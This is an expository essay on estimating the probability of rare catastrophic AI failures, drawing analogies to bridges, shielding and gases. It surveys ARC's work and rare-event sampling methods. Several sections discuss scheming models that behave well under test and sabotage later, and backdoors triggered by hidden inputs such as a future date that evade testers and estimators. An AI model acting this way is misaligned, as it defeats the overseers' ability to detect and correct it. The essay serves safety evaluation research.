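# Adversarially placed failures and the analogy between physical systems and trained AI

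## The objection and what it is about

Engineers and physicists often estimate the probability of events that nobody has seen happen. They use a simplified description of the system because they cannot track every molecule of a gas or every grain in a steel beam. Some AI safety researchers, chiefly at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, hope to estimate in a similar way how likely an AI model is to do something catastrophic. The usual objection is that a trained model may contain failures that a person, the model or the training process put where the estimator cannot see them, whereas failures in physical systems are not placed that way.

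A bridge and an AI model could fail with equal probability. The bridge collapses under a load so heavy that it occurs on one day in a million. The model behaves exactly as its developers want, except on the one input in a million that leads it to conclude that the year is 2032, when it does something disastrous. The second case follows an example in *Low probability estimation* (2025), a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, in which the model works out the year from the dates on the newspaper articles it receives.

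The engineer's figure would satisfy most people who have to cross the bridge, but the same figure for the model would satisfy far fewer. The difference is how the weakness came to be where it is. Rarity and suddenness do not explain the difference, because the failures are equally rare and brittle steel also breaks with little warning. A bridge may have a weak point that the engineer's calculation overlooks, but the oversight is not why the weak point is there. Developers train a model until it stops misbehaving on the inputs they check, so any remaining misbehaviour is on inputs they did not check, and the checking is part of the reason.

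### What the probability refers to

Both figures depend on a rule for drawing cases. An *input distribution* is the stated rule for drawing inputs when estimating a probability, such as "a random news article from 2025". The *catastrophe probability* is the chance that a model produces a catastrophic output on an input drawn from a stated distribution. For Hilton's model and news articles from 2025, that chance is practically zero.

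Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the quantity as Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is drawn from the input distribution D, M is the model, and C is a test that returns 1 if the output is of the bad kind and 0 otherwise. The probability depends on both the model and the input distribution. Drawing the articles from 2032 instead of 2025 raises it from practically zero to nearly one, with no change to the model. The main reason Hilton gives for caring about tiny probabilities is that a shift in the inputs can make them large.

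The loads on bridges also shift, since lorries get heavier over the decades. But if traffic changes in exactly the way the engineer's load model leaves out, that is bad luck.

### Why testing runs out

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs and a tester tries n inputs at random, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. With p at one in a million and n at 10,000, the model has a 99% chance of passing every test. After n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. For 10,000 tests, that bound is three in ten thousand, which is too high if a failure would be catastrophic and the model will answer a billion queries.

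David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), using the same budget, that 10,000 clean tests cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in a trillion. A clean record has a probability of about 90% under the first rate and almost 100% under the second, so it favours the second by only 1.1 to 1, although the second model is ten million times safer. Wu and Hilton put the limit at roughly 1/n for n tests. When the failure rate is well below that, the tester's average is almost always zero, so 10⁻¹⁰ looks the same as 10⁻²⁰. More computing lowers the limit, but even a billion runs of the model will usually miss failures much rarer than one in a billion.

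The same problem arises outside AI. Engineers do not build a million bridges to count how many collapse. They use a *coarse model*, a description that keeps a few summary quantities and discards the remaining detail. A physicist does the same when describing a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignoring where each molecule is. An estimator that relies on a coarse model has a *blind spot*, which is the set of differences between systems, or between inputs, that do not change its estimate. For example, an estimate that uses only the average strength of a bridge's steel is the same whether the weak steel is scattered through the deck or all in one bolt. For most physical systems this does little harm, because almost all the arrangements that share the same summary behave alike.

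### The 2024 proposal

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme goes back to its 2024 essay *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The essay's running example is an AI engineering assistant that receives project descriptions and suggests actions, and that must never suggest one that does large-scale harm. The standard precaution is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developers train the model until those inputs no longer do so. But if the red team finds no such inputs, it may just have had too little time, and users with more time may find some later.

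The essay also considers a worse case, *scheming*, which it calls deceptive alignment. A scheming model behaves well during training and testing so that it can pursue other goals later. For example, an assistant might give sound engineering advice while it suspects a test, then sabotage a project once the stakes are real. A red team testing such a model is looking for inputs that the model itself is trying to recognise and treat with care.

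The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed estimating the probability that a red team would ever produce a bad input, instead of asking it to find one. A red team is a process that produces inputs, so it defines a distribution, and this probability is meaningful even if the team has never produced a bad input. The estimate would have to come from the structure of the model. The essay gives the example of a detector that flags an action only if it is too large in 20 directions at once. If an analyst finds the feature inside the model that drives each direction, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred, then multiplying gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. *Competing with sampling* (2025), a later ARC essay, shows how much effort this could save. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by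 sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

Hilton's 2032 model is an example of how the method might work on a schemer. A tester who changes the dates on old newspaper articles will probably get something else wrong, such as the name of the president, and a capable model will notice. So the tester randomises the name and other details, hoping that some combination would be convincing, without needing to know which. If Hilton's estimator finds three neurons that each check one detail, and determines that the model behaves badly when all three fire, it can give bad behaviour a probability above zero without a single example of it.

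ARC's 2024 essay gives an argument that a rough estimate would be good enough. A catastrophic plan is complicated, so a benign model is very unlikely to produce one by accident. A scheming model only needs to mistake a test for a real opportunity. Even if it rarely does so, its catastrophe probability should be far higher than the benign model's, and the estimator only has to detect that gap. The essay acknowledges that this argument fails if a scheming model expects a particular input that the red team doesn't know about and can't construct. The tester's distribution would then give that input almost no weight, so the estimate would be low and useless. Matolcsi similarly doubts that anyone can write down suitable distributions, because every sample would have to look realistic to the model.

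The first experiments did not go the way ARC had hoped. Wu and Hilton used small language models of one, two and four layers. They chose single output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, established the true values with about four billion runs per distribution, and gave each method a budget of about 65,000 runs. Methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated into its tail did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling, which seeks out inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for that selection, did best. This result is awkward for ARC's programme, because importance sampling works only if somebody can find the bad input.

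Work on both lines has continued. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model makes it possible to estimate harmful-output probabilities near 10⁻⁴ for a given query from only 500 samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies an estimator from the wider rare-event literature to a model's activations. The estimator's guarantee holds only to the extent that a fitted description of those activations matches the real ones.

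### The objection

The objection applies to that proviso. Each shortcut past sampling replaces the missing observations with an assumption, such as that three conditions are independent or that a fitted curve holds in the tail. ARC's 2024 essay gives an example of how such an assumption can fail. A coarse model of a neural network can be built by keeping only the averages and correlations of the activity in each layer and carrying them forward from one layer to the next. Suppose the network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but the coarse model doesn't capture the connection between them, so it treats them as separate coin flips and puts the chance of agreement at one half.

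That example shows where someone could hide a failure from this estimator, although nobody in it is trying to deceive anyone.

Michael Winer stated the contrast with nature in June 2026, in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC wants *mechanistic estimates*, which come from a model's weights and structure and never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Yet nobody can deduce from first principles how often users ask for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to count. Winer argues that counting is acceptable for the users but not for the model because gradient descent, the procedure that trains the model, has heavily optimised its parameters "to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us". Nature's parameters have not been optimised in this way.

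"To fool us" is a stronger claim than "to look good to us", which requires no intention from the model or anyone else, because training rewards good behaviour only on the inputs it covers. Fooling us requires something more, such as scheming or a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that someone has built into a model and that appears only on inputs containing a particular *trigger*. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code until a certain phrase appears in the request. The 2032 model has a backdoor, triggered by the date, if a saboteur wrote the date check into it, and it is scheming if it arrived at the strategy of waiting on its own. An *adversarially placed failure* is any failure whose location a person, a model or a training process selected because a check does not detect it there. The saboteur's date check qualifies if the saboteur chose 2032 because no tester would have convincing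 articles from that year.

Security engineers have long worked with the same distinction. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, contrast Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by chance, with Satan's, where an opponent makes them go wrong at the most inconvenient moment. In one of their cases, the designers of a prepayment electricity meter protected the value on each token but not the tariff code, and tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per unit kept a meter running almost forever. Random corruption of tokens would hardly ever have produced that result. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, adds that the adversary does this "again and again", so a defender cannot dismiss the first loss as a fluke. In these cases the opponent tampers with the system from outside, whereas a scheming model would be both the system and the opponent.

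### Three positions

One response is that the analogy with physics fails. Coarse models work in physics because the details they ignore have no tendency to combine in ways that make the models wrong. If training can produce such a tendency, then the success of coarse models with gases and bridges is no evidence that they will work for trained AI. Dmitry Vaintrob, in a comment under Hilton's 2024 post *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives a reason to doubt this response. Some assumptions in physics require an exact equality, so a small change to the system breaks them. Others, which Vaintrob calls open, survive any small change, so training could break them only by altering the system in a large and noticeable way. An estimator that relied only on open assumptions might therefore be safe from a hostile model. But Vaintrob's example comes from quantum field theory, and someone would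 still have to find its counterpart in neural networks.

A milder view keeps the analogy but asks for a different kind of answer. Physicists usually have a *typical-case estimate*, which is accurate on average over a class of systems but may be far off for a member that someone has selected. The model's overseers would need a *worst-case guarantee*, a bound that holds for every member of the class, however someone chose it. ARC leans this way. Its executive director argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that machine learning systems differ from other computational systems only in being more complex, so predictions from their mechanism could in principle agree with experiment as well as estimates in physics do. In the same post, the director puts the chance that such explanations are practical to find at below 50%. Winer accordingly describes the goal as an adversarially robust estimator. But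 no efficient method is likely to be accurate for every possible program, as ARC concedes in its 2024 essay, so any guarantee has to be less precise or cover only part of the class.

The relevant distinction may also be between selected and unselected systems, rather than between physical systems and AI. *Selection* here means choosing one system out of many by a criterion, as opposed to receiving a typical one. The basis for this view is an example in ARC's essay about logical formulas, which are neither natural nor trained. Suppose a formula has 100 clauses, each of which names three variables and fails for exactly one of their eight possible settings. A random setting satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million, that it satisfies the whole formula. That figure is exactly right as an average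 over randomly chosen formulas. But if someone picks a formula in which every clause is satisfied whenever the first variable is true, at least half of all settings satisfy it, while the same calculation still gives 1.6 in a million.

If that is the dividing line, a bridge can fall on the same side as a trained network. A steel supplier who knows which beams the inspector will test, and delivers sound steel only for those, makes the engineer's estimate worthless in the same way. Natural data that someone has poisoned also falls on that side, and Winer makes an exception for it. An untrained network with random weights belongs with the gas. The 2024 essay adds that anyone who knew how the formula was picked would know not to treat it as random, so the harm that selection does to an estimate may depend on how much the estimator knows about the system's history.

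## How rare events are estimated without tracking every detail

Engineers can simulate a bridge instead of building a million of them, but if the bridge collapses in only one year out of a billion, almost every simulation will end with it intact, just as almost every real test would. Physicists and engineers therefore use methods that extract more information from each run. The two main ones are importance sampling and splitting, both of which *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) dates to the 1950s. Large-deviation theory, a branch of probability theory, is used to calculate how quickly a probability shrinks as a system grows, without any runs.

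All of these methods leave out most of the system's detail, but their users have to know something about how failures happen. If they are mistaken about that, their estimates can be badly wrong.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means drawing cases from a distribution in which failure is common and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the true probability of a case x, and q(x) its probability under the altered distribution. Then

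Pr(failure) = E_q[ (p(x) / q(x)) · F(x) ],

where F(x) is 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise, and E_q is the average over cases drawn from q. If the altered distribution makes a failure a thousand times more likely than it really is, each sighting of it counts for a thousandth.

Suppose the heaviest load on a beam each year follows a bell curve, and the beam breaks if that load is at least six standard deviations above the average. The chance of that is about one in a billion. An engineer can shift the whole curve up by six standard deviations, so that about half of the simulated loads break the beam. To correct for the shift, a load z standard deviations above the true average gets a weight of e^(18 − 6z), which is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at the breaking point and falls quickly for heavier loads. A thousand simulated loads are enough to estimate the chance of breaking to within about 8%. Plain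 sampling would need about 150 billion for the same accuracy.

The engineer has to know that the bell curve still holds six standard deviations out, where nobody has measured, and which way to shift it. The direction is easy to know for a beam that can only break under a heavy load, but harder when a structure can fail in several ways.

Suppose a dam can overflow in two ways. In any year, the chance that an extreme storm overwhelms it is 10⁻⁹, and the chance that an ordinary storm arrives while a gate is jammed is 9 × 10⁻⁹. An engineer who has thought only of extreme storms simulates them in half of the runs and draws ordinary years in the other half. After 10,000 runs, about 5,000 have ended in an overflow, and the estimated chance of overflow in a year is 10⁻⁹ with an apparent error of 1%, although the true chance is ten times higher.

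The formula is still right on average, but only because about one engineer in 22,000 would draw a year with a jammed gate and an overflow, and would then report a figure about 20,000 times too high. All the others would report a figure ten times too low, and nothing in their results would look wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage and points out that pushing harder for failures can make it worse, because the altered distribution may concentrate on the few failures that are easiest to find.

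### Splitting

Splitting leaves the distribution unchanged and gives extra runs to cases that are already partway to failure. Radiation shielding is one example. Engineers call a thickness that lets through a tenth of the radiation a tenth-value layer, which for gamma rays from cobalt-60 is roughly 20 centimetres of concrete. If each layer lets through a tenth of what reaches it, one gamma ray in a billion gets through nine layers, which together are less than two metres thick.

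To estimate that by splitting, an engineer starts 1,000 simulated rays at the front of the shield. About 100 of them reach the end of the first layer. The engineer discards the others, copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and lets each copy continue on its own random path. After nine rounds, the estimate is the product of the nine survival rates:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₉ = 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

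With 1,000 runs per round, the relative variance of each survival rate is (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. These variances add up to 0.081 over the nine rounds, so 9,000 short runs can estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event with a relative error of about √0.081, or 28%. With N plain samples, the relative variance is about 1 / (N × 10⁻⁹), so the same accuracy takes about 12 billion samples.

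These figures are for an ideal case in which the runs in each round are independent. In practice, copies of the same ray share a past, so the estimate is usually less accurate. For the ideal case, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that the estimate is right on average, however many runs the method replaces at each step.

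*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* shows that the error is smallest when every level is equally hard to pass. As such levels get closer together, the relative variance approaches −ln(p)/n, which gives an error of about 14% for p = 10⁻⁹ and n = 1,000. Engineers don't have to know the right spacing in advance, because they can set the levels during the runs, for example by always discarding the worst tenth. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) finds that with many runs this is as accurate as the best fixed levels. Researchers have used splitting well beyond simple shields. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) cites work on neutron streaming in three dimensions and on shape changes in a small molecule, alanine dipeptide.

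All of this requires a score that measures how close a run is to failure. For the shield, the score is depth. The ideal score would be the probability that a run in its present state eventually fails, but calculating that is usually infeasible. Yang and colleagues work out the size of the calculation for GPT-2, a small language model that chooses each token, or piece of text, from 50,257 options. Even for a ten-token answer, the calculation has to cover about 10⁴⁷ possible answers. Before the first token, the ideal score is the same probability the researcher wants to know, so anyone who could calculate it would not need to estimate it.

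A combination lock with nine digits shows what happens without a useful score. If the lock clicks whenever a correct digit goes in, there are nine levels, each with a chance of one in ten, and splitting works as well as it does for the shield. If the lock is silent until all nine digits are right, a guess with eight correct digits looks the same as a guess with none, so splitting has no survivors to copy and is no better than plain sampling. The chance that 9,000 guesses all fail is 99.999%. When they all fail, the standard algorithm stops and returns an estimate of zero, as *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) describes.

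A physical system can be like the silent lock even if nobody designed it that way. For example, a neutron from a cosmic-ray shower can flip a bit in a memory chip. An engineer who scores the chip by its temperature and voltage will find no intermediate levels, because both are normal until the bit flips, but tracking the neutron as it comes down through the roof gives many levels. A failure may therefore be isolated under one description of a system and preceded by many intermediate levels under another, and splitting only works if somebody finds the right description.

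A bad score does not bias the estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) prove for one form of splitting that the estimate is right on average however the runs are grouped. But with the silent lock, the estimate is zero almost every time, and about 100,000 times too high on the rare occasion when a guess succeeds.

### Large deviations

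Large-deviation theory deals with systems made of many parts, such as a gas. Each molecule in a box is equally likely to be in the left or the right half. The probability that at least a fraction a of n independent molecules are on the left, where a is more than half, is roughly

e^(−n·I(a)), with I(a) = a ln(2a) + (1 − a) ln(2(1 − a)).

The function I is called the rate function, and for a = 60% it is about 0.02. With 1,000 molecules, the formula gives a probability of about 2 in a billion. The exact probability is about 13 times smaller, because the theory captures only the exponent and ignores factors that change more slowly. This hardly matters for large systems. A cubic centimetre of air contains about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ molecules, so the exponent is about −5 × 10¹⁷, and nobody will ever see 60% of them on one side. The calculation doesn't use the position of any particular molecule.

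If there are several routes to failure, each has its own exponent, and the most likely route increasingly dominates as the system grows. Suppose a system can fail by one route with probability e⁻²⁰ and by another with probability e⁻²⁵. Failures by the first route are about 150 times as common. If the system doubles in size, both exponents double, and the ratio grows to about 22,000. In a large system, an analyst can therefore find the most likely route and ignore the rest. Knowing that route also helps with importance sampling, because it shows where to concentrate the samples. The beam is most likely to break under a load just above six standard deviations, so six is the right distance to shift the curve.

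An analyst who overlooks the most likely way for a rare event to happen will underestimate its probability, and the error grows exponentially with the size of the system. The estimate can also be wrong if the parts are not independent, because the ignored details may not average out. Suppose the 1,000 molecules move in ten clumps of 100. Each molecule is still on the left half the time, so a coarse model that records only this average does not change. But the probability that at least 60% of the molecules are on the left rises from about one in seven billion to 38%, because this now requires only six of the ten clumps to be there.

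All the errors described so far can occur without an adversary, although selection can make them much more likely than in a typical system.

### Importance sampling on language models

Wu and Hilton presented their experiment on small language models at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used eight input distributions, such as random English words or random fragments of Python code, and drew each input token independently. For each pair of model and distribution, they picked 256 rare output tokens at random and estimated how often the model would choose each one.

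One method of importance sampling adjusts each position in the input separately, favouring tokens that tend to raise the model's score for the target. It can miss interactions between tokens, such as when the target becomes likely only if the last two input tokens are the same. Another method takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs that give the target a high score. In tests, the first, simpler method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

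The better of the two extrapolation methods records the model's internal activity just before it outputs a token. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different records, so that 65,000 records yield about four billion artificial ones. Recombining them is valid only if the parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The other method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any token, and it did barely better than giving the same answer every time.

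The scoring makes importance sampling's lead over extrapolation harder to interpret. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which the scoring rule penalizes infinitely, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that nobody would have those probabilities in practice, and shows that importance sampling often gives zero for the rarest tokens. The true values are also uncertain. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, four billion runs produce only about four hits, so the reference figure has an error of about 48%.

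These tokens were rare by accident, not because anyone had hidden them. The model's score for a token usually rises gradually as the input gets closer to producing it, and both kinds of importance sampling rely on this. So the experiment provides little evidence about a backdoor whose trigger works like the silent lock. Wu and Hilton give an extreme example in which their ranking of the methods would be reversed. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, importance sampling fails because nobody can find an input that produces a particular hash. But the probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

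The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still prefers extrapolation, partly because of the hash example. Another reason is that researchers would like to train a model to have a lower estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which is adversarial training. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have done better than the ones in the experiment.

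Later work has moved from single tokens to whole answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Rico Angell and colleagues asked five safety-trained models, with up to about 14 billion parameters, 313 harmful questions from a standard benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74% of the questions.

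Angell and colleagues made the unsafe copies by taking the average difference between each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then adding it to the model's activity as it wrote. If a copy differs too much from the original, a few of its samples get huge weights and the estimate becomes unstable. So the team blended the copy with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. With 1,000 samples per question, the results mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples, and the method was 10 to 20 times more efficient overall.

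That comparison left out every question for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it tested the method only on failures that plain sampling could already find. The team also did not hide any failures in the models. Their unsafe copies are good at finding answers that the original can give but has been trained to refuse. A backdoor unrelated to refusal could be like the jammed gate at the dam, a route to failure that the altered distribution does not make more common. Angell and colleagues add that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that the automated judge fails to recognise.

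A more basic limitation is that the randomness in this study comes from the model's answer to a fixed question, whereas in Wu and Hilton's it comes from the input. If the question does not contain a backdoor's trigger, the chance of a harmful answer may really be tiny. A correct estimate of that chance would not show what happens when the trigger is present.

The team's results show how much the input can matter even without a backdoor. They had another model rephrase each question in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹². For one rephrasing, it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher.

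Yang and colleagues estimated rarer events by changing the model's weights instead of its activity. They trained the altered model with a score that rises as the output gets closer to the event, so they needed no examples of the event to start. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 10⁻⁹, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ in their most easily checked setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. On the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for these events were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability. However, someone still has to know which event to look for to write the score.

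### Splitting on language models

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses a form of splitting. It measures closeness to failure by the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token, and it moves towards failure through the model's internal activity instead of through text. On Wu and Hilton's models, it had less bias than their better extrapolation method. The extrapolation method did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Because splitting works with internal activity here, it may arrive at a pattern that no actual text would produce.

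Liu and colleagues apply splitting to the text itself, using a method borrowed from physical simulation. Each partly written answer carries a share of the total probability. At regular intervals, they group the answers by a score or by the model's internal activity, copy those in thinly populated groups and drop some from the crowded ones, adjusting the shares so that each group's total stays the same. This saves computation if the activity helps predict early on what an answer will contain, but the groups would be of little use if nothing distinguished a harmful answer until the model began to write it.

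In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), physicists at the University of Nottingham, adapt a related technique from chemistry. They cut a finished story at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours the rare property they are studying. Their model writes simple children's stories, and one of their questions is how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Readability suits this method well because it can change gradually from one version to the next.

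Yang and colleagues tried the technique on events they had checked independently, and it found no instances of those with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the small changes between versions, which rarely reach a failure isolated from the rest. The technique is a rival to their own method, so their comparison may be somewhat unfavourable to it. Still, the result is what we would expect from the silent lock example.

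### Extrapolating from more common failures

Researchers can measure more common failures and extend the trend to rare ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each query, they measured the probability that the model's answer shows a given harmful behaviour, even if that probability was far too small for the behaviour to appear in a normal test. They then forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

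The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. A query that produces the behaviour with probability p has a score of −ln(−ln p). For many kinds of distribution, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in their test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

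The researchers tested the method on queries that ask for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 queries for each substance. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method's forecasts were too low, which gives developers false confidence, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. For most of these tests, the "behaviour" was one fixed sentence of instructions, because its probability takes little compute to calculate.

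Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares estimating rare events to measuring the temperature of a lake at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The method could fail in a similar way to a lake prediction made in summer, when many lakes have a warm upper layer and a much colder one below, with a sharp change between them. Measurements from the upper layer alone would show a smooth trend and lead to a wrong prediction for the bottom.

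The models that Jones and colleagues tested had no planted failures, and a planted failure could behave like the cold layer. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a trigger that always produces the harmful instructions. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no trigger, in which case the ten highest scores and the line through them are the same as for a clean model. But among 90,000 queries after release, there is an 83% chance that at least one contains the trigger. The test could miss the trigger even if the test queries and the later ones came from the same distribution, as the method assumes. That assumption fails if attackers adapt their queries to the model, a case Jones and colleagues leave to later work.

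Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), extend a trend across models instead of across queries. They start with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy modified to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. At each step of an answer, both models score every possible next token, and mixing the scores in different proportions creates a series of models between the two. Compliance with harmful requests is common in the copy and rare in the original, and the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in roughly a straight line as the original's share of the mix grows. Pernice and Aranguri therefore measure the rate where compliance is still fairly common and extend the line to the original.

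Pernice and Aranguri started with 200 harmful requests and kept those that the original model refused in all of 100 attempts. The task was to identify which of these it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method did this as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer attempts, and it also beat importance sampling. The 30-fold reduction therefore applies to ranking requests by risk, which a method can do well even if its probability estimates are wrong. They say that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

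This study did not include a hidden failure either. The method needs a second model in which the failure is common, and removing refusals produces one only if refusals were suppressing that failure. If the requests do not contain a backdoor's trigger, neither the original model nor the copy without refusals will show the backdoored behaviour, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

These methods are also hard to check on very rare failures, because the usual check is brute-force sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers ten open models and several commercial ones that outsiders can only query. Its estimates agree closely with plain sampling wherever both were possible, and it claims accuracy only in that range. Planting failures would help here too. Someone who builds a backdoor and chooses how often its trigger appears in the inputs can know the failure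 probability almost exactly, even at 10⁻¹⁵, and could then test whether an estimator given only the model and the input distribution comes close to it.

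## What selection does to an estimate

Estimators that ignore most of a system's detail give the same answer for many different systems. Imagine that 100 bolts hold up a bridge deck and that five of them are weak, but the engineer does not know which five. If the three bolts at one corner are all weak, the deck falls. When the weak bolts are in random positions, the chance of that is

(5 × 4 × 3) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 1 in 16,000.

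A saboteur who decides where to put the weak bolts can make failure certain. An engineer who knows only that five bolts out of 100 are weak would estimate the same risk as if the weak ones had been placed at random.

### The average and the worst case

Let s be a system in full detail, p(s) the probability that it fails, and m(s) its coarse description. The typical-case estimate for a description c is the average over all the systems that share it:

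p_avg(c) = E[ p(s) | m(s) = c ].

An adversary who has to match the description but can choose everything else will pick the worst of those systems:

p_max(c) = max p(s), over all s with m(s) = c.

For the bridge, p_avg is about 1/16,000 and p_max is 1. The coarse model is safe against selection only if p(s) varies so little among systems with the same description that p_avg and p_max are close.

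A different deck would meet that condition. If all 100 bolts share the load equally and the deck falls only when more than ten are weak, five weak bolts won't bring it down wherever the saboteur puts them. The same description is therefore safe to use for this deck but not for the other one. An analyst has to judge a coarse model by whether the detail it discards affects the failure, not by how much it discards.

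People who receive a typical system rarely have to worry about this. At most one system in t can have a failure probability of t times the average or more, because otherwise the average would be higher. If a deck's weak bolts are in random positions, there is therefore at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is 1,000 times as dangerous as the average deck. The same reasoning limits the effect of a small amount of selection. If a saboteur tries N random arrangements and keeps the worst, the expected failure probability is at most N times the average, or about 0.6% for 100 arrangements.

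Selection can be measured in bits. Choosing one candidate out of 2ᵏ is k bits of selection, and it can multiply the average failure probability by at most 2ᵏ. The saboteur needs about 14 bits to make a collapse likely, and could get them by trying 16,000 arrangements or by knowing which corner matters. For a cubic centimetre of air, picking out an arrangement with 60% of the molecules on one side would take more than 7 × 10¹⁷ bits, so adversarial selection is not a practical concern there.

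### What a clean test record still proves

Random testing does not rely on a coarse description, and selection does not weaken its basic guarantee. The 3/n bound holds because, when the failure rate is 3/n or more, n independent random tests have at most a 5% chance of missing every failure. That chance does not depend on where the failures are or who put them there. If a model fails on one input in a thousand, random tests find the failures equally often whether a saboteur chose those inputs or they went wrong by accident.

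Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon can claim only that the risk is below about 3%. The rule is an approximation, which they give for more than 30 cases.

The guarantee holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, the model behaves the same way in both settings, and nobody chose the model by its results on those tests. The first condition fails for Hilton's 2032 model if the test articles date from 2025. The second fails for a scheming model if it can recognise a test, because a clean record then shows only how the model behaves when it detects one.

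A developer can break the third condition by accident. Suppose they train 100 versions of a model, each with a failure rate of 3/n, and run n tests on each version. About five versions will pass every test by luck. If the developer releases one of those and reports only that version's results, the usual 95% confidence no longer applies. Accounting for all 100 attempts raises the upper bound on the failure rate to ln(100/0.05)/n, or about 7.6/n.

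An adversary may not have to break any of these conditions. In its 2024 essay, the Alignment Research Center points out that an AI system typically spends more time in use than in training. Even a hostile model that cannot tell the two apart could therefore cause catastrophes at random, with a constant probability low enough to get through training but high enough to succeed eventually. If that probability were one in a million per query, the model would almost certainly pass 10,000 tests and then cause about 1,000 catastrophes in a billion queries.

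The 3/n bound is still correct for this model, but it is too weak to help. A tester who wants a much lower figure has to assume something about untested inputs, and selection can make that assumption false.

### Estimates below the reach of testing

ARC's example shows how large the error can be. A catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. Multiplying these frequencies gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸, which assumes the conditions are independent. Without that assumption, all three could hold together on as many as one input in a million, or never. If a single hidden trigger, such as a phrase in the input, switches on all three, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

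A careful tester would probably catch that version, because the hidden condition should turn up in about three of the three million runs used to measure the separate frequencies. If the tester checked those inputs for the other two conditions, they would find that both held as well.

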